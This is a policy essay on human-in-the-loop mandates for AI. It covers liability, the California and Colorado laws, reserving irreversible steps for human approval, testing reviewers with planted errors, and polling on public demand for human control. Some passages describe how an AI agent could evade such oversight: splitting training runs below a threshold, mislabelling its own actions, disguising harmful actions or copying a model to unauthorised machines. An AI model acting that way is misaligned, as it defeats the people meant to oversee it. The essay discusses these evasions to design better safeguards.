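Developers can also defend themselves in court by blaming the user. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) describes how this works in American law. A company instructs users in its manual to supervise the product and correct its failures, and refers to the manual in its warranty. If the product then hurts someone, the company argues that the user failed to supervise it. Tschider writes that "humans have become the safety in otherwise unsafe systems". Tesla, for example, told drivers in its manual to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act immediately, even when using a feature called Full Self-Driving. Tschider reported that Tesla had until then defeated most lawsuits over crashes, mainly by arguing that the driver was responsible for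 supervising the car.

Tesla created that duty through its own documents. The worry is that a mandate would create the same duty for every developer in a sector, and a company could then tell a court that the law had made the reviewer responsible. Htin goes further in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, arguing that a regulator who requires a task people cannot reliably perform is "mandating a breach of duty".

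Htin explains the problem with the Learned Hand formula, which American courts often use to judge negligence. Skipping a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a doctor could check a scan for $20 and so prevent a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $50,000 loss. The expected loss is $50, so skipping the check is negligent. But if the software finds tumours from patterns that no human eye can see, the doctor cannot verify the result and B is effectively infinite. The doctor would then not be negligent under the formula, but would still violate a statute that required verification.

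A developer that does not pay for the harm its product causes has less reason to make the product safe. But a legislature could avoid this by stating in the mandate that the developer remains liable. The argument is also weaker for catastrophic harm, which could exceed what any company could pay.

### Critics with different aims

Critics of mandates want different things. Scholars of algorithmic accountability, such as Green, want institutions to answer for the systems they choose. Most would keep some human role but not treat it as the main safeguard. Passi and Singh, for instance, want the companies that build and deploy agents to share the work of oversight, with audit rights and independent review of failures.

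Labor advocates worry about what the required job would be like. Khan warns that algorithmic systems can displace workers' judgement, eroding their skills and authority and eventually lowering their pay. A business could advertise that it keeps a human in the loop while reducing a nurse or caseworker to watching a screen. Khan still regards the laws as a hard-won protection against full automation and points to union contracts as models for stronger ones, so her criticism supports campaigning for better mandates.

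Some people concerned with AI safety would focus on the systems themselves. Htin, a lawyer who works on AI safety, calls human oversight a starting point and would require developers to show that their systems are robust. Under Htin's proposal, courts would presume negligence if a system caused harm that nobody could explain, unless the developer had followed a recognised safety standard. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, observes that oversight breaks down when reviewers work too fast, cannot see the underlying data or answer to an institution that rewards speed. PauseAI and ControlAI focus on limiting development, which shows their priorities but is not in itself an argument against mandates.

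Opponents of AI regulation can argue that human review slows decisions and sometimes makes them worse. Military writers have made both points, though they were discussing weapons and not arguing against regulation. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, argues that a system sometimes works less well with a human in the loop. An article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that people in machine-speed systems will become bottlenecks, then bundle decisions together or defer to the AI to keep up. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. The combination lost accuracy when the AI was better than the person, and gained accuracy when it was not.

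A reviewer can make an AI system's decisions less accurate. Suppose the system gets 95 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a reviewer reverses ten of them. If two of those ten were wrong and eight were right, the number of right decisions falls to 89. Reversals improve accuracy only if more than half of them correct errors, which gets harder as errors become rarer. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equal. If one of the two errors would have destroyed a power station and the eight wrong reversals each caused an hour's delay, the reviewer was worth having. An insurer and a safety advocate could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same reviewer's record.

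The critics' objections also don't all apply to the same law. A reviewer who approves everything in five seconds adds almost no delay and cannot lower the system's accuracy. Review may be slow and sometimes wrong when the reviewer investigates each case, but then it isn't an empty formality. Advocates who use both kinds of objection need to say which kind of mandate they expect to get.

### What else the effort could achieve

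The opportunity-cost argument applies even if mandates do some good, as long as another campaign would do more with the same money, attention and legislative time.

The value of a campaign depends on how much it changes the outcome. Suppose a mandate has a 30 per cent chance of passing without safety advocates and 40 per cent with them, while a law requiring independent safety tests has a 2 per cent chance without them and 10 per cent with them. The mandate is far more likely to pass, but advocates add almost as much to the testing law's chances (8 percentage points) as to the mandate's (10). If the testing law would prevent five times as much harm, campaigning for it would prevent four times as much expected harm. These figures are invented, but part of the pattern is plausible, since unions and professional associations already support human-in-the-loop bills, whereas few groups outside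 AI safety lobby for tests of dangerous capabilities.

The calculation can also favour mandates. Safety advocates might improve a bill that would have passed anyway, for instance by extending it to AI development. A joint campaign might attract donors who would never pay for work on technical testing, so it would not take money from that work. And if the testing law has no real chance of passing, its greater value is not a reason to campaign for it instead.

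### What the critics need to be true

The case against campaigning rests on five factual claims:

- Required reviewers usually cannot notice and stop an advanced system's harmful actions, and better training or design would not change this much.
- Companies would satisfy mandates with powerless reviewers or move the work out of reach of the law, and legislators would not prevent it.
- Mandates make officials or the public more willing to accept unsafe systems, and so weaken the demand for technical safety.
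- Under the laws that legislatures are likely to pass, liability would shift from developers to reviewers.
- Campaigning for mandates would use resources that could otherwise go to a more valuable measure with a real chance of passing.

Critics do not need all five claims to be true. If the first and last are true, safety advocates have a good reason to spend their money elsewhere, but mandates might still be harmless. To show that mandates make people less safe, critics need the third or fourth claim, or evidence that reviewers add more dangerous errors than they remove. Even if the first claim is true, it does not refute the argument that people can refuse wrongful orders. To refute that, critics would have to show that the reviewers companies actually hire would be too few, or too easy to replace, for their refusal to matter.

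## The case for a narrower or better-tested mandate

Some people accept the public's demand for a human decision-maker but want legislators to write a different law. They would regulate the conditions around the reviewer, make institutions justify a system before using it, make companies prove that a review took place, or require human approval only for a few irreversible decisions. A legislature could combine these proposals, because each addresses a different weakness of a simple mandate. Their shared drawback for campaigners is that every added condition gives opponents something to bargain away.

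### Regulating the whole system

Crootof and colleagues trace many bad mandates to the MABA-MABA trap. The name comes from lists engineers once made of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A legislator who thinks this way may see that software handles unusual cases badly and conclude that adding a person will fix the problem. But people behave differently when they work with a machine, partly because of automation bias. Crootof and colleagues would therefore regulate the person and the machine as one system, including the design of the software, the reviewer's working conditions and the organisation around them.

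They also want legislators to decide why the person is in the loop. The table lists the nine roles they identify, with an example of what a law might have to guarantee for each.

| Role | What the person is there to do | What a law might have to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias or a poor fit with the case | Information beyond the system's output |
| Resilience | Keep things safe when the system fails | A way to stop it, and regular drills |
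| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Time to form reasons of their own |
| Dignitary | Treat those affected as people | A conversation with them |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Enough control to deserve the blame |
| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that someone took care | A reviewer the public has reason to trust |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A minimum time for each decision |
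| Warm body | Keep a job | A minimum number of staff |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Training in how to explain it |

One person can rarely fill all these roles well. A benefits officer whose job is to slow decisions down will frustrate the claimants the officer is also supposed to help through the system. AI safety advocates mostly need the corrective, resilience and friction roles. A law that gave a resilience role to the staff who monitor an AI developer's agents would have to provide for night shifts and practice in shutting the agents down, but would need few rules about explaining decisions to the public.

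Crootof and colleagues take railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as examples of successful regulation of whole human-machine systems. In American nuclear plants, the regulator licenses each control-room operator individually, and operators train on simulators. But reactor designs change slowly, and engineers know many of the ways they fail. A developer may replace its AI agents several times a year, and nobody has a comparable record of accidents from which to build a simulator. A legislature that tried to regulate the whole system might impose vague duties to provide "appropriate" training and design.

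Supporters can reply that a law can state the person's role in a sentence and leave the engineering detail for a regulator to add later. If a statute requires staff to be able to halt a developer's agents within a minute, an inspector can check this by asking them to do it.

The article is less useful for deciding whether to have a mandate at all. Price is optimistic about medical AI, Crootof expects disasters from autonomous weapons, and the three write that they "generally can't agree with each other" on such questions. They agree only that legislators who put a person in the loop should do so more carefully.

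### Justifying the system before anyone uses it

Green would start earlier, with the decision to adopt an algorithm. His proposal, institutional oversight, has two stages. First, a government agency would write a justification for using the algorithm in high-stakes decisions. The agency could not use an algorithm that violated fundamental rights, suited the task badly or was untrustworthy, even if a person checked every result. It would also need evidence that its form of human oversight worked and that the algorithm improved its staff's decisions. Second, the agency would publish the justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it.

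Suppose a child-welfare agency wants software that scores reports of neglect. It gives caseworkers 1,000 old cases with known outcomes, half with the score and half without. They judge 400 of 500 cases correctly without the score and 390 of 500 with it. Under Green's proposal, the agency could not adopt the software, even if it promised that a caseworker would always make the final decision, because it has no evidence that the software helps. Many of the laws that Green surveyed would let the agency adopt the software on the basis of that promise.

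Green designed this proposal for government, and it is harder to apply to companies. Voters have an obvious claim to approve how a public agency treats them, but a weaker one to approve a private company's internal procedures. An AI developer's evidence might include security details that would help an attacker. A public hearing on software might attract only the vendor and a few campaigners.

For AI developers, a licensing body could take the public's place, examining the confidential evidence and publishing its decision with reasons. This would lose much of the democratic part of Green's proposal but keep the requirement that developers produce evidence before their agents start work. The body would also have to decide how much an updated agent could differ from the approved one before the developer had to reapply. Developers would have good reason to object to reapplying for every small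 update, but if they never had to reapply, the original evidence would soon be out of date.

### Proving that someone reviewed the decision

Two American states have started to ask for evidence of human review. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses" Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The reviewer's doubts therefore carry more weight than they would if the reviewer could only comment.

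The employee must also receive a written notice that a person reviewed the decision. If a case reaches court and the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. That should cover a warehouse that automatically dismisses workers whose productivity scores fall below a certain level.

The law is much less likely to catch a score based on bad data. Suppose a packer's scanner keeps losing its connection, and the software records each gap as idle time. The reviewer may corroborate the score with the same data that produced it, so a manager could open the scanner log, see the gaps and confirm the dismissal. Earlier versions would have made this harder. According to a California Legislature analysis, one draft required an independent investigation whenever an automated system assisted in such a decision. A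 later analysis shows that legislators had limited this duty to employers who relied primarily on the system's output, and the final law requires only corroboration.

Legislators also removed workers' right to sue. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and the penalty is $500 per violation. If an hour of a manager's time costs $60, skipping an hour-long review is cheaper whenever the chance of a penalty is below 12 per cent, although prosecutors may also seek punitive damages and legal fees. The law is also untidily drafted, as its burden-of-proof clause covers "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", wording apparently left over from an earlier version. An employer might therefore argue that the clause doesn't apply to firing. Supporters may have felt they had to accept a weaker law. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI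 Firings* (2026) notes that Newsom had vetoed an earlier version the year before.

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, covers software that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), a company does not escape the act just because a person reviews each output. The rules that the attorney general adopted in November 2026 go further by presuming that a score, rank or recommendation influenced a decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding (quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*).

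The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently analysed substantial information other than the software's output, and had enough time, knowledge of the subject and authority to conduct their own review. A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence. In one example from the rules, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies at first, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

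Colorado's act is better at exposing token reviewers than at ensuring that companies use real ones. The presumption decides only whether the act covers the software. A company that loses that argument can still let its software reject applicants, provided it gives the required notices and explains each rejection within 30 days, because the act does not require a person to take part in the original decision. An applicant who asks for human review should get it within 45 days, and AI may not assist the reviewer. But PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that companies may decline some requests.

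California's privacy rules, which are separate from SB 947, create a similar incentive. They do not cover a decision if a person with the necessary understanding and authority has analysed it (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). In both states, a company can avoid other duties by genuinely reviewing a decision, or at least by documenting a review.

The documents can still mislead. Suppose the manager in Colorado's example saw the scores first and then read every work sample with those scores in mind. The records would show that the manager had enough time, enough information and full authority, but not whether the manager would have noticed a bad score. An employer could also produce evidence of disagreement by rejecting the software's choice for a few unimportant vacancies. Some of the most consequential decisions also fall outside the act. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules*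 (2026) explains that the act does not apply to state and local governments, the kind of institution that most worries Green, and that it generally exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law.

Businesses tried to narrow the rules before Colorado adopted them. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, objected that the state's threshold was far lower than California's. The lenders' association AFSA (2026) wanted fixed rules, such as a minimum credit score, to count as evidence against the presumption. A lender could then have avoided the act by showing that a cutoff had decided the case, even if nobody had looked at it. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months before companies had to comply. The attorney general cannot enforce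 the act until 14 days after a federal court rules on a motion by the AI company xAI, which has challenged the act, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

Critics can fairly say that both states check whether a review took place, not whether it worked. But under a simple mandate, a worker or regulator usually has to show that a review was a formality, and the company holds the evidence. A presumption requires the company to keep that evidence, and the company loses if it has none. The same approach could work for AI development. A law could presume that an agent, not a person, decided to start a training run unless the developer had records of what the approver examined, for how long, and with what power to refuse.

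### Reserving a few decisions for people

A law could also require human approval for a short list of actions and leave the rest to software. Governments say, for example, that people will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. For AI development, the list might include training runs above a certain size, changes to safety tests, copying a model, and giving an agent wider permissions.

A mandate that covers only a short list of actions gives approvers time to think. Suppose a developer's agents take 60,000 actions a day, of which four are on the list. Reviewing every action for one minute would take 1,000 hours a day, or 125 people working eight-hour shifts. Having two people separately spend three hours on each of the four would take 24 hours, or three full-time staff. Each approver would have time to read the plans, question the engineers and ask for another test.

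Proposals of this kind are still scarce. Even the Pro-Human AI Declaration does not list steps that only a person may approve. Crootof and colleagues raise the question of whether to delegate "weighty or irreversible decisions" to machines at all, but leave it open. A California Assembly committee's analysis of a bill on overseeing AI that operators use to run their systems suggests that industry opponents' main objection was resolved once its author agreed to remove an incident-reporting system. This is only one bill, but it suggests that companies may worry more about reporting failures than about having to oversee the AI. If so, a list of steps reserved for human approval might pass more easily than an incident-reporting law, though possibly because companies expect it to change little.

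Somebody still has to recognise that an action is on the list. An agent, or an engineer in a hurry, could divide one large training run into ten that each fall below the limit. A thousand small code changes might together weaken a safety test even though none looked important. If the AI system sorted its own actions into reserved and ordinary ones, the safeguard would depend on the system it was supposed to restrain.

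Developers could reduce this problem by controlling access instead of relying on labels. The software that allocates computing power could add up everything a project had used and, at the limit, stop allocating more until two people entered keys that no agent could obtain. This would deal with the divided training run, but not with the gradual weakening of a test. It would also make the mandate depend on good computer security, so advocates would need technical safety work even to enforce a requirement for human approval.

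The approvers' independence matters too. If both work for the developer, the executive who wants the training run may also decide their promotions. A law could require one of them to come from a regulator or an outside auditor, though this would cause some delay and make leaks more likely.

### Testing the reviewers

None of these proposals establishes that a reviewer would notice a dangerous action. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways to check, with Article 14 of the EU AI Act in mind. An auditor could use a checklist, asking whether overseers have been trained and whether the system has a stop button. This is cheap, but a company could tick every item and still have overseers who miss most errors. Researchers could instead run an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time,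 and count how many errors the overseers detect and how many bad decisions they override.

A legislature could build such an experiment into a mandate. Suppose regulators secretly plant 200 known errors among the decisions awaiting review, and reviewers catch 150, or 75 per cent. The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200), or about 6 percentage points, so the reviewers' true rate for errors like these is probably between 69 and 81 per cent. If the law requires 70 per cent, the company passes on the measured rate, but the regulator could not be confident that the true rate is above 70. If reviewers caught 75 per cent of 800 planted errors, the margin would fall to 3 points and the company would clearly pass. The law should therefore specify both the required rate and how certain the regulator must be that reviewers meet it.

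Reviewers could also meet a required catch rate by rejecting everything, so the regulator would have to measure how many sound decisions they rejected and limit those as well. It should also report serious errors separately. Suppose 20 of the 200 planted errors were dangerous, and reviewers caught 8 of those and 142 of the other 180. The overall catch rate would still be 75 per cent, although they had missed more than half of the dangerous errors. With only 20 examples, the margin of error on the 40 per cent catch rate for dangerous errors would be about 21 points either way, so a regulator concerned with catastrophe would need to plant many more of them.

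The choice of threshold is partly political. The technical bodies writing Europe's standards for human oversight have the expertise to design a test, but legislators should decide how many missed errors society accepts. A single catch rate would also make little sense across different uses. If a system makes ten serious errors a year and reviewers catch 75 per cent of them, an average of 2.5 get through, which might be tolerable in lending but not in a power station. A law could instead limit the expected number of serious errors that remain after review. A company could then comply by improving either the system or the review. For example, if a system made only four serious errors a year and reviewers caught half of them, two would get through, slightly fewer than in the first case.

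Companies would have strong reasons to game the test. They could put their best reviewers on duty when they expected it, give them more time, or train them to recognise the kinds of errors the regulator usually plants. Regulators could respond by choosing the dates themselves, basing the planted errors on real failures, and comparing how fast reviewers work on test days and other days. They would also need to stop planted errors from taking effect when reviewers approve them, since otherwise a real applicant might be refused a loan. Airport security has used a version of this method for years, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

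Making the test resemble ordinary work is harder. If the regulator hid 200 errors among 10,000 decisions, reviewers would meet one in every 50 decisions. If the system's real error rate were one in 1,000, they would see errors about twenty times as often as usual and might stay more alert. To plant 200 errors at the real rate, the regulator would need 200,000 decisions. Twenty reviewers who each handled 100 a day would take 100 working days, and the developer might have replaced the system by then.

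Langer and colleagues also warn that experiments need trained researchers, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat them after a system or its staff change. They suggest combining experiments with checklists, for example by running an experiment where a checklist gives no clear answer. They think inaction is risky too, because without testable standards small businesses won't know whether they comply, and almost any arrangement could count as compliant. A company can always argue afterwards that its form of oversight was the best available.

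Some qualities have no agreed right answer to test against. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. A regulator can plant a loan refusal based on the wrong income and expect every competent reviewer to reject it, but reviewers may reasonably disagree about whether a correctly calculated refusal is fair. Planting errors therefore works best for testing whether reviewers catch factual mistakes and forbidden actions, such as an agent's request to copy a model to an unauthorised computer.

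Even there, regulators can plant only errors they have thought of. A reviewer who catches 95 per cent of them might still miss a new kind of failure, or an action that a capable AI system made to look harmless. Regulators could ask specialists to disguise the planted errors as well as possible, perhaps with the help of another AI system. A poor result would then be good evidence that the reviewers could not control the system, but a good result would show only that they could catch the errors those specialists invented.

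## What people want when they ask for a human decision-maker

"Keep a human in charge" is easier to campaign on than a law that sets how many planted errors reviewers must catch. Polls suggest that most Americans agree with the slogan, but they could mean two different things by it. Some may want a person who can stop a bad decision, and would object if they learned that the reviewer lacked the time or power to do so. Others may be content to hear that somebody was involved. If most voters are in the first group, advocates can use public opinion to defend the strict parts of a bill, but if most are in the second, legislators can satisfy them by requiring a reviewer who has no real control.

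### The 2026 polls

At least five national polls of Americans covered human control of AI in 2026. The Future of Life Institute based its poll on the principles of its own Pro-Human AI Declaration. The often-quoted figure on lethal force comes from *Flash Survey* (2026), which Morning Consult conducted for a think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, during a dispute between the Department of War and the AI company Anthropic. Quinnipiac University telephoned people at random for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), while the other four pollsters worked online. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* had the largest sample, and YouGov asked about the widest range of tasks.

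| Pollster | Sample (2026) | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 1,004 likely voters, 19–20 February | Should AI stay under human control, with people deciding what to delegate, or have more independence for speed and scale? | 77% control, 11% independence |
| Future of Life Institute | Same | Should people have the authority and capacity to understand, guide, limit and override AI? | 85% agree |
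| Morning Consult | 1,976 adults, 25 February | Should a human always make the final decision before any use of lethal force? | 79% yes |
| Quinnipiac University | 1,397 adults, 19–23 March | If AI were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, which would you rely on? | 81% both together, 14% human only, 3% AI only |
| YouGov | 1,126 adult citizens, 26–29 June | Would you let AI decide whether you get a job, with no human review? | 55% definitely not |
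| Rutgers University | 5,154 adults, 5 July–1 August | What part should AI play in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and medical priority? | Under 10% would let it decide unsupervised; 45–54% want no AI at all |

These pollsters had different sponsors and methods, so campaigners can be fairly confident about the direction of opinion. Support also crosses party lines. On lethal force, Morning Consult found 81 per cent support among both Democrats and Republicans.

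It is less clear that the public wants a human in the loop. A respondent could endorse both of the Future of Life Institute's statements, like the Declaration's clauses, without wanting a person to approve each decision. The lethal-force question comes closest to a mandate, since it requires a person to decide every time.

Many people would go further than a human-in-the-loop mandate. In the Rutgers University survey, 34 per cent would let AI assist with hiring but not make the final decision, which is roughly what a mandate would produce. A larger group wanted no AI in such decisions. A law that reserves the decision to people, like the Texas law on health benefits, would suit them better than one that adds a human reviewer to the software.

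Mandates also do not appear to be more popular in polling than the other measures AI safety advocates could seek. In the Future of Life Institute poll, 83 per cent agreed that operators must be able to shut down powerful systems promptly, 77 per cent wanted independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous ones, and 72 per cent wanted independent safety standards. These results are not far from the 77 per cent who chose human control, given the margin of error of 4.7 points. An advocate who prefers outside testing can therefore claim almost as much public support.

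### What the questions leave out

A Future of Life Institute survey asked respondents to choose between pairs of opposing statements. In the broadest pair, the first statement combined human control with protection for children, strong privacy rights, limits on concentrated power and corporate accountability. The second described fast progress with few rules, in which markets decide what works. Respondents preferred the first by 80 per cent to 10. But a parent who cared only about chatbots and children would also have chosen it, as would someone who just disliked the alternative.

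The question on human control was narrower, and it included the possibility that independent AI might bring speed and scale, but not what a respondent would have to give up. People might answer differently if human review of every insurance claim meant waiting three more weeks or paying $10 more a month. Questions that present a single statement are even easier to agree with, because people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable and lose nothing by doing so.

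Quinnipiac University came closer to testing a trade-off when it asked people to assume that the AI was more accurate than a human. Of those asked, 81 per cent wanted both the AI and a human, and 14 per cent wanted only a human. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, took the result as a sign of how little people trust AI. But those who wanted both may have expected the two together to catch more than either would alone, and so seen no loss of accuracy. They might be wrong, since adding a person can make a more accurate AI's decisions worse. Only those who wanted a human alone clearly accepted less accuracy.

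Support can shrink once people hear the other side's reason. Morning Consult found that 67 per cent thought technology companies had a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even against the government's wishes. When another question offered the alternative of giving the military full access for the sake of national security, 53 per cent backed the companies' right to set limits. The two questions differ in other ways, so the 14-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the trade-off alone. Still, it suggests that an opponent's advertising could reduce a 77 per cent majority.

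Conjoint experiments are a better way to study trade-offs. Researchers ask people to choose between two options that differ in several respects at once, and work out from many such choices how much each feature matters. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between hiring systems eight times each. The systems varied in who made the decision, whether applicants could appeal, and what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 per cent).

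Having a human decide raised the chance that people chose a system by about 27 percentage points. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 of every 100 qualified applicants raised it by about 28 points, and the difference between the two effects was too small to distinguish from zero. So, on average, a human decision-maker mattered about as much as that reduction in wrongful rejections. This is much stronger evidence than a poll question that involves no trade-off. It doesn't show that most job seekers would accept the extra rejections to have a human decide, though, because the averages mix how many people prefer a feature with how strongly they prefer it. The respondents also had no real job at stake.

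Patients may value accuracy more than a clinician's presence. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) describes a survey in which accuracy mattered more than any other feature of an AI-assisted medical visit, although a clinician's presence still made people 18.4 per cent more likely to choose the visit.

### Whether opinion would move a legislature

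State legislatures have already passed human-in-the-loop laws, so the demand is strong enough to produce some legislation. We cannot tell from polls how much of this is due to voters and how much to the unions that lobbied for the bills.

Legislators also want to know whether the issue will change anyone's vote, which the pollsters' published results don't show. The nearest evidence is about what worries people most. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a pollster reports that when voters must choose, they lean towards worrying about economic disruption rather than AI escaping human control. Their biggest worries are unreliable AI models and jobs lost to AI. This favours mandates on hiring and firing, which concern both human control and jobs, over mandates on AI training.

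The public also pays little attention. When Morning Consult asked adults about the Anthropic dispute over military use of AI, 56 per cent had heard little or nothing about it. Broad support is enough to pass a bill with an attractive name even when few people are paying attention, but legislators then have less reason to defend the bill's details. California's "No Robo Bosses" Act, for example, kept its name and its human reviewer but lost the independent investigation and the workers' right to sue.

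Demand for human decision-makers might also fall as people get used to AI. In a YouGov survey, 52 per cent of people who use AI at least daily said they would let it negotiate a major purchase without human oversight, compared with 8 per cent of those who never use it. If using AI causes this difference, advocates have a reason to act soon, but people who were already comfortable with AI may simply use it more. Rutgers University found that the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 to 72 per cent in under two years, while confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at about 46 per cent. This is some evidence against a quick decline in demand.

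A related worry is that people care less about decisions that don't affect them. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice Over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* summarises a meta-analysis in which people strongly preferred human advice when they had to act on it, but considered AI advice equally valid when they were bystanders. Voters are bystanders to decisions about a training run, but not to decisions about their own job applications. However, an experiment on public decisions, described below, found no clear difference between the procedures people wanted for themselves and those they wanted for the public.

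### How much approval a token reviewer earns

Polls rarely describe what the human does, so their results can't show whether people want a human to have control or only to appear to have it. Researchers can test this in experiments by changing the reviewer's role and asking people how fair or legitimate the procedure seems.

Studies conflict on whether people see human or algorithmic decisions as fairer, according to *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review that covered fourteen studies comparing the two. Adding a person to an algorithm more often improves how people see its decisions. Martin and Waldman, in *Governing Algorithmic Decisions*, found that human involvement made algorithmic policy decisions seem more legitimate, and that the importance of the decision also affected perceived legitimacy. But people don't always rate a hybrid as highly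 as purely human decision-making. *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* compared politicians, AI systems and the two together in an experiment with 572 people, who rated existing EU decision-making as the most participatory and accessible.

The most useful comparison for campaigners is in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) asked 1,598 Americans to rate procedures for three public decisions: where police should search people for weapons, which pupils a school should admit, and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about only one of four procedures. In two of them, an official had the final say and could consult an algorithm. In one of these two, the official also always analysed the case independently, while in the other, the official usually relied on the algorithm alone.

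| Procedure | Fairness (1–7) | Expected accuracy (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, with an official who always analyses the case | 5.20 | 5.2 |
| Official without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Algorithm, with an official who sometimes analyses the case | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm alone, which no official can override | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Compared with the algorithm alone, the diligent official raised participants' ratings of fairness by 0.56 points, and the official who mostly followed the algorithm raised them by 0.20. An agency whose official investigated only one case in ten would therefore save about nine-tenths of the time spent on investigations and still keep a little over a third of the gain in perceived fairness.

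The less diligent official also scored about as well as an official working without an algorithm, and the small gap could be due to chance. People who want a human decision-maker may therefore accept a good deal of delegation.

All the differences are modest, and even the algorithm alone scored above the middle of the scale. That is hard to reconcile with the Rutgers survey, in which fewer than one in ten would let AI decide unsupervised. People may tolerate a fully automated procedure when they read about it in isolation but reject it when offered a human alternative. The participants were also not typical voters, since they came from an online marketplace for paid tasks and 63 per cent were men. And even the less diligent official sometimes investigated and could always overrule the algorithm, so that official was not a pure rubber stamp.

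Hermstrüwer and Langenbach told participants how hard the official worked, but rejected job applicants seldom learn how much work went into their own decisions. California now requires employers to notify dismissed employees that a person reviewed the decision, but employers need not disclose it if the review took only five seconds.

The job seekers in the study by Wang and colleagues also had little information, but they responded strongly to the mention of a human decision-maker. They were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a system if the AI made suggestions and a human decided. If the AI screened applicants first and a human decided among those who passed, the increase was 25.7 points, even though no human would see the applicants who were screened out, the people who most need a reviewer. Respondents may have expected to pass the screening, or may not have thought through what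 it meant. Either way, an employer could win most of the approval while still letting software reject applicants without human review.

*Ties of Trust* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Participants rated a tool that uses a language model to analyse political speech as more accurate when they were told that humans checked its work. Telling them that the checkers were data journalists, who should have relevant skills, did not raise the ratings further. But a reason for this was that some participants doubted anyone, expert or not, could judge politics objectively, and that reason doesn't apply to medicine or engineering.

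Other experiments suggest that people do care what the human does. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) asked 223 people about a city that uses AI to find illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI only flagged suspicious properties, and a human evaluated each flag and decided what to do. Participants considered this arrangement more able, benevolent and honest than full automation, and higher ratings of ability and honesty were associated with higher ratings of fairness.

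Two earlier studies, one of them by Yurrita and other colleagues in 2023, found no significant difference between automation with and without a human. The human in those studies only supervised the AI, checking either every decision or just those in which the system had low confidence. Yurrita and colleagues think their new result may differ because the human had a larger role, though they also measured people's reactions differently. If they are right, the public gives little credit for a person on the loop, even one who might protect them better than a clerk who approves every decision.

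The experiments suggest that most people prefer real human control when someone explains how it differs from token involvement, but accept a claim of human involvement at face value when nobody explains this. Companies could therefore satisfy the demand with token reviewers. A possible remedy is to make companies disclose what their reviewers do. Token reviewers would bring much worse publicity if the notice to a rejected applicant had to state, for example, that reviewers spent an average of eight seconds on each case and changed 3 of the last 10,000 decisions.

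### Dignity and blame

People may also want a human for reasons other than catching errors. Wang and colleagues found that the right to appeal to a human was worth about 16 percentage points on average, and that its value changed by less than 3 points as the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected rose from 10% to 30%. If people valued an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, they should have valued it more when mistakes were more common. Human involvement did not become more valuable as errors rose either, although its value was less steady.

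Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that applicants value fair procedure partly for its own sake. Earlier research supports them, since people judge a procedure as fairer when they get a hearing, even if it comes too late to change the decision. But the respondents knew only that an appeal was available, not how often appeals succeeded. Some may have assumed that a company with a bad system would also run bad appeals, which would cancel out the extra need for an appeal.

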